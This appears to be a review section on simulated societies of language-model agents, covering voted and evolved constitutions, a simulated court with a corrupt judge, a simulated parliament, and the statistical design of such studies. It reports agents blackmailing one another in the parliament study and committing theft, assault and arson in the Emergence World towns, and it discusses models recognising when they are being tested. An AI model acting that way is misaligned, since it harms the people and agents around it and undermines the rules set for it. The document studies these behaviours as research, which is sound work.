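### Rules the agents vote for

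Niranjani and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, use the same score to compare no constitution, rules the agents vote on, and rules found by search. They call the voting "deliberation", but they switched off the debate phase, so agents vote without discussing the proposals. Both the search and the voting start from a blank constitution.

Half of the study's 180 runs compare the conditions in three environments, with ten runs of each combination:

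| Environment | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods game | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules clearly did best in the first two environments. Deliberated rules did better than having no constitution in the public goods game, but their lead in the gridworld could easily be due to chance (p = .18).

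In the trading environment, where agents exchange goods to meet private goals, none of the differences is statistically significant. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps much because a good offer depends on what the other trader has and wants. Even the evolved rules were vague, such as one suggesting that agents accept fair trades.

The evolved gridworld constitution has the same seven rules as the winner of the earlier study, so this is close to a retest. The game now lasts 80 turns instead of 40, and agents can send a message and take a physical action in the same turn, so talking no longer takes time away from work. Because the old rules still won, saving turns by keeping quiet cannot be their only advantage.

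The longer game exposes a weakness in the "stability" score. An overseer that removes one agent every ten turns has removed all six by turn 60, and survival was zero in every gridworld run. A society with no members left could still score 0.458, because half of the score is based on what it built.

### When cooperation destroys value

The other 90 runs test whether the rules still work when incentives change. The evolved constitution for the public goods game has three rules: contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token to punish anyone who contributed less, and announce the intention to contribute. The search used a multiplier of 1.5, but Niranjani and colleagues also applied the rules at 1.0 and at 0.75, where contributing destroys value.

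The evolved rules went from best to worst, scoring 0.477 against 0.536 for deliberated rules. But the scores are an odd measure of how the players fared. According to the appendix, productivity is average wealth divided by what a player would earn from 40 rounds of full cooperation. That divisor is 400 tokens times the multiplier, so it shrinks as cooperation becomes less valuable.

Because of the removals, players are in the game for an average of 30 of the 40 rounds. If everyone contributes everything, productivity is therefore 0.75 and the score is 0.475 at any multiplier. If everyone keeps everything, productivity is 0.75 divided by the multiplier, and the score rises from 0.35 to 0.60 although nobody has gained a token.

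The table shows the scores, with average tokens per player in brackets. The token figures are derived from the published productivity values, and the last column is calculated.

| Multiplier | No constitution | Deliberated | Evolved | If everyone kept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 (284) | 0.380 (338) | 0.470 (444) | 0.350 (300) |
| 1.0 | 0.422 (261) | 0.465 (292) | 0.475 (300) | 0.475 (300) |
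| 0.75 | 0.513 (251) | 0.536 (263) | 0.477 (226) | 0.600 (300) |

The reversal is real, since players under the evolved rules also ended up with the fewest tokens at 0.75. However, the scores don't reflect how much wealth each group lost. Players under the evolved rules lost half their wealth while their score held steady, and the other two groups became poorer while their scores rose.

At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions come back in full, so each player should average 300 tokens whatever the group contributes. Players without a constitution averaged 261. The obvious explanation is punishment, which destroys four tokens for each one spent. The appendix reports no punishment in any of these runs. But it defines *C* in this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and the published scores are slightly lower than productivity and survival alone would give. Spending about 58 tokens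 per game on punishment would lower the scores by almost exactly that much, and would also account for the shortfall in players' tokens.

The same calculation gives about 11 punishment tokens per game with deliberated rules. Contributions make no difference to total wealth at this multiplier, so the whole advantage of deliberation would then come from less punishment.

This casts doubt on the claim by Niranjani and colleagues that deliberated rules change with the incentives. By the same calculation, players with deliberated rules contributed about a third of their tokens both at a multiplier of 1.5 and at 0.75, where they should have contributed nothing. Players without a constitution cut their contributions from about 14% at 1.5 to almost zero at 0.75. Deliberated rules seem to have done better at 0.75 because they limited punishment and required smaller contributions than the evolved rules,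 rather than because the agents had adapted them.

### Why no group voted to punish

The agents did not propose costly peer punishment in any of the 30 deliberations. Niranjani and colleagues argue that self-governing groups are reluctant to adopt sanctions against their own members, a reluctance that does not constrain a search. They believe this explains much of the difference in performance.

Rehm's fishery provides some support for the first part, since agents there usually rejected laws that would exile a named member. But in this study, 29 of the 30 groups adopted penalties of some kind. One gridworld group, for example, voted to cut the resource share of any agent that contributed too little. The agents seem not to have objected to sanctions as long as somebody else carried them out.

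One public goods constitution written by agents states that the game will automatically adjust contributions outside a permitted range, but the program had no code to do this, and nobody enforced the rule. Rehm's agents, by contrast, wrote laws as code that took effect once passed.

The figure of 30 also overstates the evidence, because only the ten public goods groups had an action designed for punishment. Gridworld agents could attack or steal, and traders could at most refuse to trade. The instructions for the search listed the punishment action with its cost and effect, but the printed instructions for proposing amendments do not mention it. The agents had read about it in the rules of the game and, if the calculation above is right, they used it. They might reasonably have left it out of their constitutions after seeing the damage.

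It is also unclear whether the evolved punishment rule had any effect. It would be a strong deterrent if everyone followed it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a player in a group of six gains 7.5 tokens by keeping its 10, but loses 15 if the other five each spend a token on punishing it. At a multiplier of 0.75, the gain is 8.75, so the rule would still deter a player from keeping its tokens, even though keeping them is then best for everyone.

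The evolved societies scored almost exactly what full contribution without any punishment would produce. All six players were instructed to contribute everything and did, so there was nobody to punish. The instruction to contribute might have been enough by itself. The study can't test this because it has neither a version without the punishment rule nor a player without the constitution.

### A legislature, a court and a corrupt judge

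*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulates four months in an isolated town with one company and three labourers. The company tries to maximise its profits, for example by cutting wages or spending less on safety. The labourers can work, negotiate, sue, protest or sabotage equipment. Language models also play the judge, who can penalise only what a law forbids, and the legislature, which reviews the cases and changes the laws.

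The main outcome is an index of the labourers' welfare out of 100, based on their wages, working hours and savings, and on the company's spending on safety. The researchers ran each setting six times, and the other columns show events per run.

| Setting | Welfare | Lawsuits by labourers | Lawsuits by the company | Protests and sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 58.75 | – | 0 | 8 |
| Laws develop from nothing | 67.52 | 7 | 0.83 | 5.67 |
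| Laws develop from nothing, with corruption | Lower (graph only) | 3.67 | 4.33 | 5.66 |
| Three labour laws at the start | 74.72 | 5.5 | 1.83 | 2.83 |
| Three labour laws, costly lawsuits | 69.63 | 5.83 | 0 | 0.33 |

Without laws, the labourers did slightly better at first because their strikes and protests won concessions. The company then tried to divide them by offering bonuses to some. It did this eight times across the six runs, and in seven cases at most one labourer kept protesting.

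Where laws could develop, the legislature began closing loopholes in the second month, and the company looked for new ones. In one version, the company set the hourly wage at 29.50 when the legal minimum was 30, and restored the legal wage after the labourers sued. The three starting laws, which set a minimum wage, overtime pay and minimum spending on safety, spared the labourers some of this conflict.

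The ranking of these settings is uncertain because there were so few runs. If the published spreads measure variation between runs, a gap as large as the one between no law and developing laws would arise by chance about 16% of the time.

Corruption had a clearer effect. Whenever a ruling or a new law favoured the labourers, the program had a 70% chance of reversing it in the company's favour. The company sued about five times as often as before, a difference far too large to be due to chance, while the labourers sued about half as often. The corrupt court thus failed to protect the labourers and also gave the company a way to act against them. Wang and colleagues add that labourers turned to protest and sabotage as exploitation grew worse, but the number of such acts was the same with and without corruption.

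Labourers filed slightly more lawsuits than before when suing meant paying a $200 fee and being counted as absent from work. The explanation Wang and colleagues suggest for the effect of costly lawsuits, that they deter labourers from suing, therefore doesn't fit the data either. The fees and lost pay may have lowered welfare directly, but welfare may not have fallen at all, since a gap this large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

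Even when the law is neutral, a court can apparently stop functioning simply because nobody expects it to work. Labourers whose instructions described the courts as useless never sued and often protested. Those with a favourable view filed an average of 9.2 lawsuits, and their welfare rose faster.

### A charter and a mediator

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates a parliament. Its 17 agents are ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. They have elaborate life stories, with fears, hidden agendas and phrases that make them lose their composure. Over ten legislative sessions, they face a 40% budget shortfall and later a water shortage, with rumours that a council member is diverting supplies to political allies.

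A minimal charter requires little more than debate and majority votes. The alternative gives legislators and the executive a list of principles, such as giving the opposition access and putting public welfare before party interest. Debate is either free or led by the mediator, which drafts compromises. Each setting also includes an electoral system, but all three with published results use first-past-the-post, so the study does not show whether proportional representation would do better.

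The main measure is a Power-Preservation Index. A program searches speeches, bills and media reports for language about actions such as suppressing the opposition or bypassing the legislature, and weights each instance by severity.

| Setting | Power-Preservation Index | Change in citizens' welfare | Policies enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal charter, free debate | 1.85 | −0.21 | 2 |
| Charter of principles, free debate | 0.92 | +0.05 | 6 |
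| Charter of principles, mediator | 0.45 | +0.18 | 9 |

Under the minimal charter, legislators threatened and blackmailed one another during the budget crisis. The charter of principles halved the index, and the mediator halved it again.

The index depends on what agents say, though, and the charter includes instructions not to manipulate procedure or put their faction first. An agent that changed only its wording to follow these instructions would still lower the index. The rise in welfare and in the number of policies suggests that more than the wording changed. But the charter of principles also comes with a supermajority requirement for procedural changes and a possible veto by the program. As with the government templates, several things change at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

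Srinivasan and Patapati report averages over several runs, but the configuration they print specifies one run per setting. Their example of a compromise the mediator reached under the charter of principles comes from a file whose name labels it as a run with the minimal charter. If the file name is correct, the mediator reached that compromise without the charter of principles, and the paper reports no results for the mediator without that charter.

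## Design problems that limit the conclusions

Several problems recur across the cases, including the uncertainty about what helped the simulated parliament. Most have a known remedy, but it usually requires many more runs, which are expensive when language models make every decision.

### The same laws with different models

When a society does well under a set of laws, the cause may be the model running the agents rather than the laws. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept the laws the same and changed only the model. It ran five copies of a virtual town for 15 days, each with ten agents and more than 40 locations. The agents had over 120 tools, which let them move, talk, trade and vote, but also punch, steal and set fire to buildings. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. New laws needed 70% approval at the town hall.

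All agents start with the same prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. These appear in a constitution, in each agent's instructions and in the tool descriptions. A "crime" is a successful punch, theft or act of arson.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
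| All four models mixed | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

The Claude and Grok towns had the same constitution, but the Claude town had no crime and the Grok town's population died out within four days. A researcher who had run only one of these towns might have attributed its outcome to the constitution. However, the study never varied the laws, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant. A different constitution might have calmed the Gemini agents.

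The figures come from a single run of each town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, chose a run they considered representative, and report that the general pattern was the same in the others. The crime counts appear in *Emergence World*, a post by Emergence AI, which built the platform, chose the measures, ran the study and employs the paper's authors. The post says it makes no causal claims about the models, yet it concludes that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures. The study tested no such architecture, and the Claude town recorded no crimes without one.

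The company has released its prompts, logs and settings, so others can check the work. A press article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), repeats the figures without mentioning that each comes from one run.

An experiment needs several rule systems and several models to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the model. Chupilkin's market experiment uses five sets of exchange rules and four models, with ten markets for each combination. Four buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Together they can gain at most 120 per period, from three trades. The table shows the percentage of that gain the traders achieved.

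| Exchange rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central auction with sealed bids | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Continuous auction, agents arrive in random order | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining in random pairs | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

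The best and worst exchange rules differ by 32 points on average, and the best and worst models by 24. But the continuous auction produced Claude's best result and Gemini's worst. The rules account for about 32% of the variation among the 20 results, and the model for about 22%. The remaining 46% comes from particular combinations of rules and model, along with some chance. Which rules work best may therefore depend on the model.

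### Wording and placebo rules

Chupilkin's program enforces the exchange rules, so they can affect the outcome even if the model's behavior stays the same. Traders who made every worthwhile deal would still achieve only 84% of the possible gain on average if the program paired them at random, because some pairs have nothing to gain from trading. The same traders would achieve 100% in the central auction. About half of the 32-point gap between these two markets could therefore come from random pairing alone.

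A constitution that nobody enforces works only through what a model does with the text, and features other than the text's meaning can matter too. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma the same strategic, payoff-maximising personality, written either as prose or as a bulleted list. With GPT-5.2, the list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points, in 30 runs per version. The largest gap between formats was about as big with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about one point with DeepSeek-V3.2.

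*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve smaller open-weight models in 9,115 runs. Changes in what the agents were told shifted their behaviour significantly in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes in presentation alone did so in only 8 of 71, but some of these effects were very large. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. The constitutions in the gridworld study differed in length and style as well as content, so presentation could explain part of their ranking.

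A placebo rule would help to test whether a rule's content matters. It has the same length, format and tone as the real rule but no bearing on the dilemma, such as a requirement to begin every message with the name of the month. If a fishery does as well with this rule as with a catch limit, the content of the limit didn't save the fish. None of the constitution studies in the previous section had a placebo. The closest in the earlier cases is the test by Shen and colleagues, where merely telling agents that their relations were neutral changed the results.

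The placebo rule also needs a version with enforcement. A harmless rule that carries a penalty is a "silly rule", and having one may make agents better at enforcing rules. Testing both versions, each in several wordings, can easily double the size of an experiment.

Another check is to remove an instruction and see whether the result still appears. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, last updated September 2026), an audit of 576 language-model simulations, applied this check to a study of fake news. The original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%, so much of the "emergent" belief had come from the instructions.

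### Recalling the textbook

The same audit tested how often models recognise the experiments they are in. It gave six frontier models the instructions from all 576 simulations and asked what each simulation was designed to study. The models were right 65% of the time overall, and about 91% of the time for public goods games and commons.

A model that can identify an experiment when prompted doesn't necessarily use that information in its choices. To test whether models recall the textbook answer or calculate the best one, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the two differed. In the usual ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third of the total. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should reject any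 offer below 40.

Of the twelve models, only the one trained for reasoning set its cutoff for offers at 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to what people do in the ordinary game. In another test, a repeated game where cooperating was the best choice in every round, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as players do at the end of the textbook version.

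Labels can trigger this kind of recall. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the larger models it tested cooperated nearly always when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even when the payoffs differed. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", the models' choices became a noisy mixture of the two.

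Putting a game into an unfamiliar story may not stop a capable model from recognising it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) turned noughts and crosses into a game about numbers that add up to 15, among other disguises, and models often identified the original game from the rules alone. Changing the payoffs is a better safeguard, because a model that recognises the game and gives the standard answer will then be wrong, but the altered game usually has no human results for comparison.

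Knowing the theory can also change how agents treat one another. In a study of friendship and enmity, the agents could see who was friends with whom, and they often cited the relevant psychological theory in their reasoning. When the audit made them infer these relations from conversation, the share of relationships that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. But inferring relations is harder than reading them, so recognizing the theory may not explain the whole drop.

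The 65% figure measures only recognition of the game, not suspicion that someone is evaluating the result. A model could recognise a public goods game without inferring that its choices are evidence about its character.

### Counts, scores and judges

Crimes per living agent per day would be a fairer measure than the total crime counts in Emergence World, because the towns lasted for different lengths of time and some lost many of their agents. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but it lasted 15 days and the Grok town only about four, so both had roughly 46 crimes a day. The Grok town's rate per living agent was probably higher, since its agents were dying off. The crime count in the mixed town levelled off at 352, which according to the company's post happened when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest the levelling off may reflect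 growing restraint, but three survivors have far fewer opportunities to rob each other.

The scoring can also reflect the designer's idea of a good society. Akkil and colleagues consider it healthy if agents cast 55–85% of their votes in favour of proposals, and treat higher figures as rubber-stamping. The Claude agents voted in favour 98% of the time, across 58 proposals, but agents that settled their disagreements before voting would get the same figure. The Stability Score reflects a similar judgement, because its weights favour output over survival. Publishing the separate measures takes no extra work and lets readers apply their own weights.

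Language-model judges differ widely on how often a study's instructions push agents towards a particular result. The PIMMUR audit used six models to check for this, and on average they flagged about half of the studies' instructions. But GPT-5.6 flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 only 27%, so a researcher who used just one model could have reported a very different figure. On 33 simulations that people had also assessed, the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

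It helps to check a language model judge against facts where possible. When its judge flags a lie about money, Emergence World compares the statement with the agent's actual balance and counts only confirmed cases. Abuse of power leaves no such record, so people have to read the transcripts. This takes a lot of reading when even rare false alarms matter. To show with 95% confidence that a judge wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 innocent passages, readers would need to check about 3,000 such passages and find none wrongly flagged.

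### Three of ten against seven of ten

Suppose that three of ten societies survive under one law and seven of ten under another. This looks like a big difference. But if the law made no difference, the ten survivors could be any ten of the 20 societies, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them. Of these, 16,526 put three or fewer survivors in the first group:

| Survivors in the first group | Ways |
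|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,025 |
| 3 | 14,400 |

With ten in each group, a gap at least as large as three survivors against seven would arise by chance 17.9% of the time (Fisher's exact test), which is inconclusive by the usual 5% standard. A gap of two survivors against eight would meet that standard, at 2.3%.

Small experiments also miss real differences. If the true survival rates were 30% and 70%, a comparison with ten runs per law would reach the 5% significance level only about 24% of the time. With 30 runs per law, the same percentages would mean survival in 9 runs under one law and 21 under the other, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance only 0.4% of the time if the laws made no difference to survival.

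With three runs per law, even a result of zero survivors under one law and three under another would occur by chance 10% of the time. *CoopEval* also runs each combination of models only three times, so its evidence comes from averages over many combinations rather than from any single one. The comparison of government templates had only about ten runs per cell. More runs are easy to add when the agents need little compute, as in the reconstruction of Axelrod's norms game, which used a thousand.

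Repeating a simulation doesn't reduce every kind of uncertainty. Average cooperation in Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model, so researchers would learn little about other models from a thousand runs with one. Testing many outcomes also risks false positives, because about one in 20 comparisons will pass the 5% significance threshold by chance even if nothing has any effect. Researchers can guard against this by naming their main comparison in advance. Bin Tareaf published his analysis plan about three hours before the first run.

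### Pressures the designer chose

Nobody knows whether the simulated town's 70% chance of a corrupt reversal is close to the rate in real courts, and the results might differ at 20%. Few simulations of this kind use data from real societies as a reference. In the PIMMUR audit, 36% of all the simulations did, but only 8% of those on norms, compliance and sanctions.

If no data show how strong a pressure should be, a researcher can raise it in steps and report the level at which each rule fails. This is more informative than a single test, but five levels require five times as many runs, and it still doesn't test how pressures combine. Most of the experiments apply one pressure at a time, but a real drought may bring hungry newcomers and bribed wardens with it.

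Emergence World gets some of its realism from live news and weather feeds, which designers can't control. Researchers therefore can't repeat a run exactly unless they switch the feeds off. The platform allows this, but it makes the simulation less realistic.

A rule may also do well because someone tuned it to the test. In the public goods game, the rules found by the automated search went from best to worst at a multiplier the search had never used. Any rule that a designer revises after it fails also needs a test under a pressure that played no part in the revision.

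A held-back pressure works only once, however. If the rule fails and the designer revises it, the next test needs a new pressure.

### From simulations to people and deployed agents

The harshest critics doubt that these societies tell us anything about people. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, argue that researchers often validate the wrong thing. For example, researchers may accept a simulation meant to test a social media platform's rules because its posts read like real posts, even though this doesn't show how users would respond to the rules. At worst, researchers only ask a language model whether its own output is believable.

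Bin Tareaf's results support the critics on the effect of an institution, the point that matters most here. Eight of eleven models contributed close to human levels to a public good in the first round, but none did in the final round. The option to punish raised contributions in the human experiment he used for comparison but significantly lowered them in four of nine models. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most. A simple rule-of-thumb agent that contributes when others do came much closer to the human pattern, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%.

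*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) finds that groups of language models can cooperate about as much as human groups even though their individual members don't behave like people. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies found less variation among simulated people than among real ones. A simulated society without extreme members could make a weak rule look safe, since one determined free-rider may be enough to make the rule fail.

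Defenders such as Anthis and colleagues (2025) consider these simulations a promising research method. Agents built from interviews have reproduced the survey answers of a thousand people, although Bin Tareaf notes that they do worse in interactive economic games. Ye and colleagues take a middle position, noting that all empirical methods are sensitive to design choices and that other fields have developed ways of dealing with this. They think a result deserves more weight if it holds when the format, design and model change, though still less than evidence from people. Results used for policy advice should have to pass the strictest checks.

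As their defenders argue, inexpensive simulations can suggest which rules are worth testing on people. The case for using them to predict a rule's effects is much weaker, given how the models responded to punishment.

For conclusions about deployed AI agents, it doesn't matter whether the simulated agents resemble people, because they are AI agents themselves. They do need the same model, tools and instructions as the deployed agents, and the same kinds of agents around them. Emergence AI reports that agents running on Claude committed crimes in the mixed town, though none did in the Claude town, and suggests that they learned bad norms from the other agents. They may also have been responding to theft or hunger. One mixed town can't settle which explanation is right, but a test among copies of the same model could clearly miss such behavior.

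The best remedy is to test the system that will be deployed, alongside agents from other developers. Chupilkin warns that companies may change a model without changing its name, so even an exact repetition may give different numbers. The test results therefore go out of date quickly, and each update means paying for a new test.

### A worked design

A fishery like GovSim's can deal with many of these problems at once. Up to five agents fish for 12 months, and the main outcome is whether the lake survives the year. There are five kinds of society:

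| Society | Written rule | Fine for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Placebo: begin every message with the name of the month | None |
| 3 | The same placebo | Yes |
| 4 | Catch limit | None |
| 5 | The same catch limit | Yes |

Societies 2 and 3 have a harmless placebo rule, and societies 4 and 5 have a catch limit. The program enforces the rule in 3 and 5, and nobody enforces it in 2 and 4. Comparing 2 with 4 shows whether the rule's content matters without enforcement, and comparing 3 with 5 shows whether it matters with enforcement. Comparing 2 with 3 shows the effect of enforcing the placebo. The two rules have the same length and tone, and the fines are equal.

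Each society faces four conditions. The researchers know three from the start: ordinary fishing, a drought that shrinks the lake, and a greedy newcomer. Someone outside the team picks the fourth and keeps it secret until the rules are final. If this person chose false information, for example, the program would sometimes report an agent's catch as twice what it was. An enforced limit would then sometimes fine agents who had obeyed it, a problem the researchers had no chance to prepare for.

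The experiment uses three models from different developers, and 30 runs for each combination of society, condition and model. Ten of the 30 use each of three wordings of the instructions. The number of runs is

$$5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 30 = 1{,}800$$

of which 450 belong to the secret condition. The researchers also need trial runs to choose the catch limit and the fine. Ten for each model under each known condition add 90, for a total of 1,890. If an agent makes one decision about fishing and sends two messages a month, a run takes up to 180 calls to a model, and the whole experiment about 340,000.

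Before starting, the researchers name their main comparison, society 5 against society 3 under the secret pressure, tested separately for each model. If the lake survived in 21 of 30 runs with the limit and 9 of 30 with the placebo, a gap that large would arise by chance 0.4% of the time, or 1.2% after correcting for testing three models. Ten runs per combination would shrink the main experiment to 600 runs, but it would then detect a true difference of this size less than a quarter of the time.
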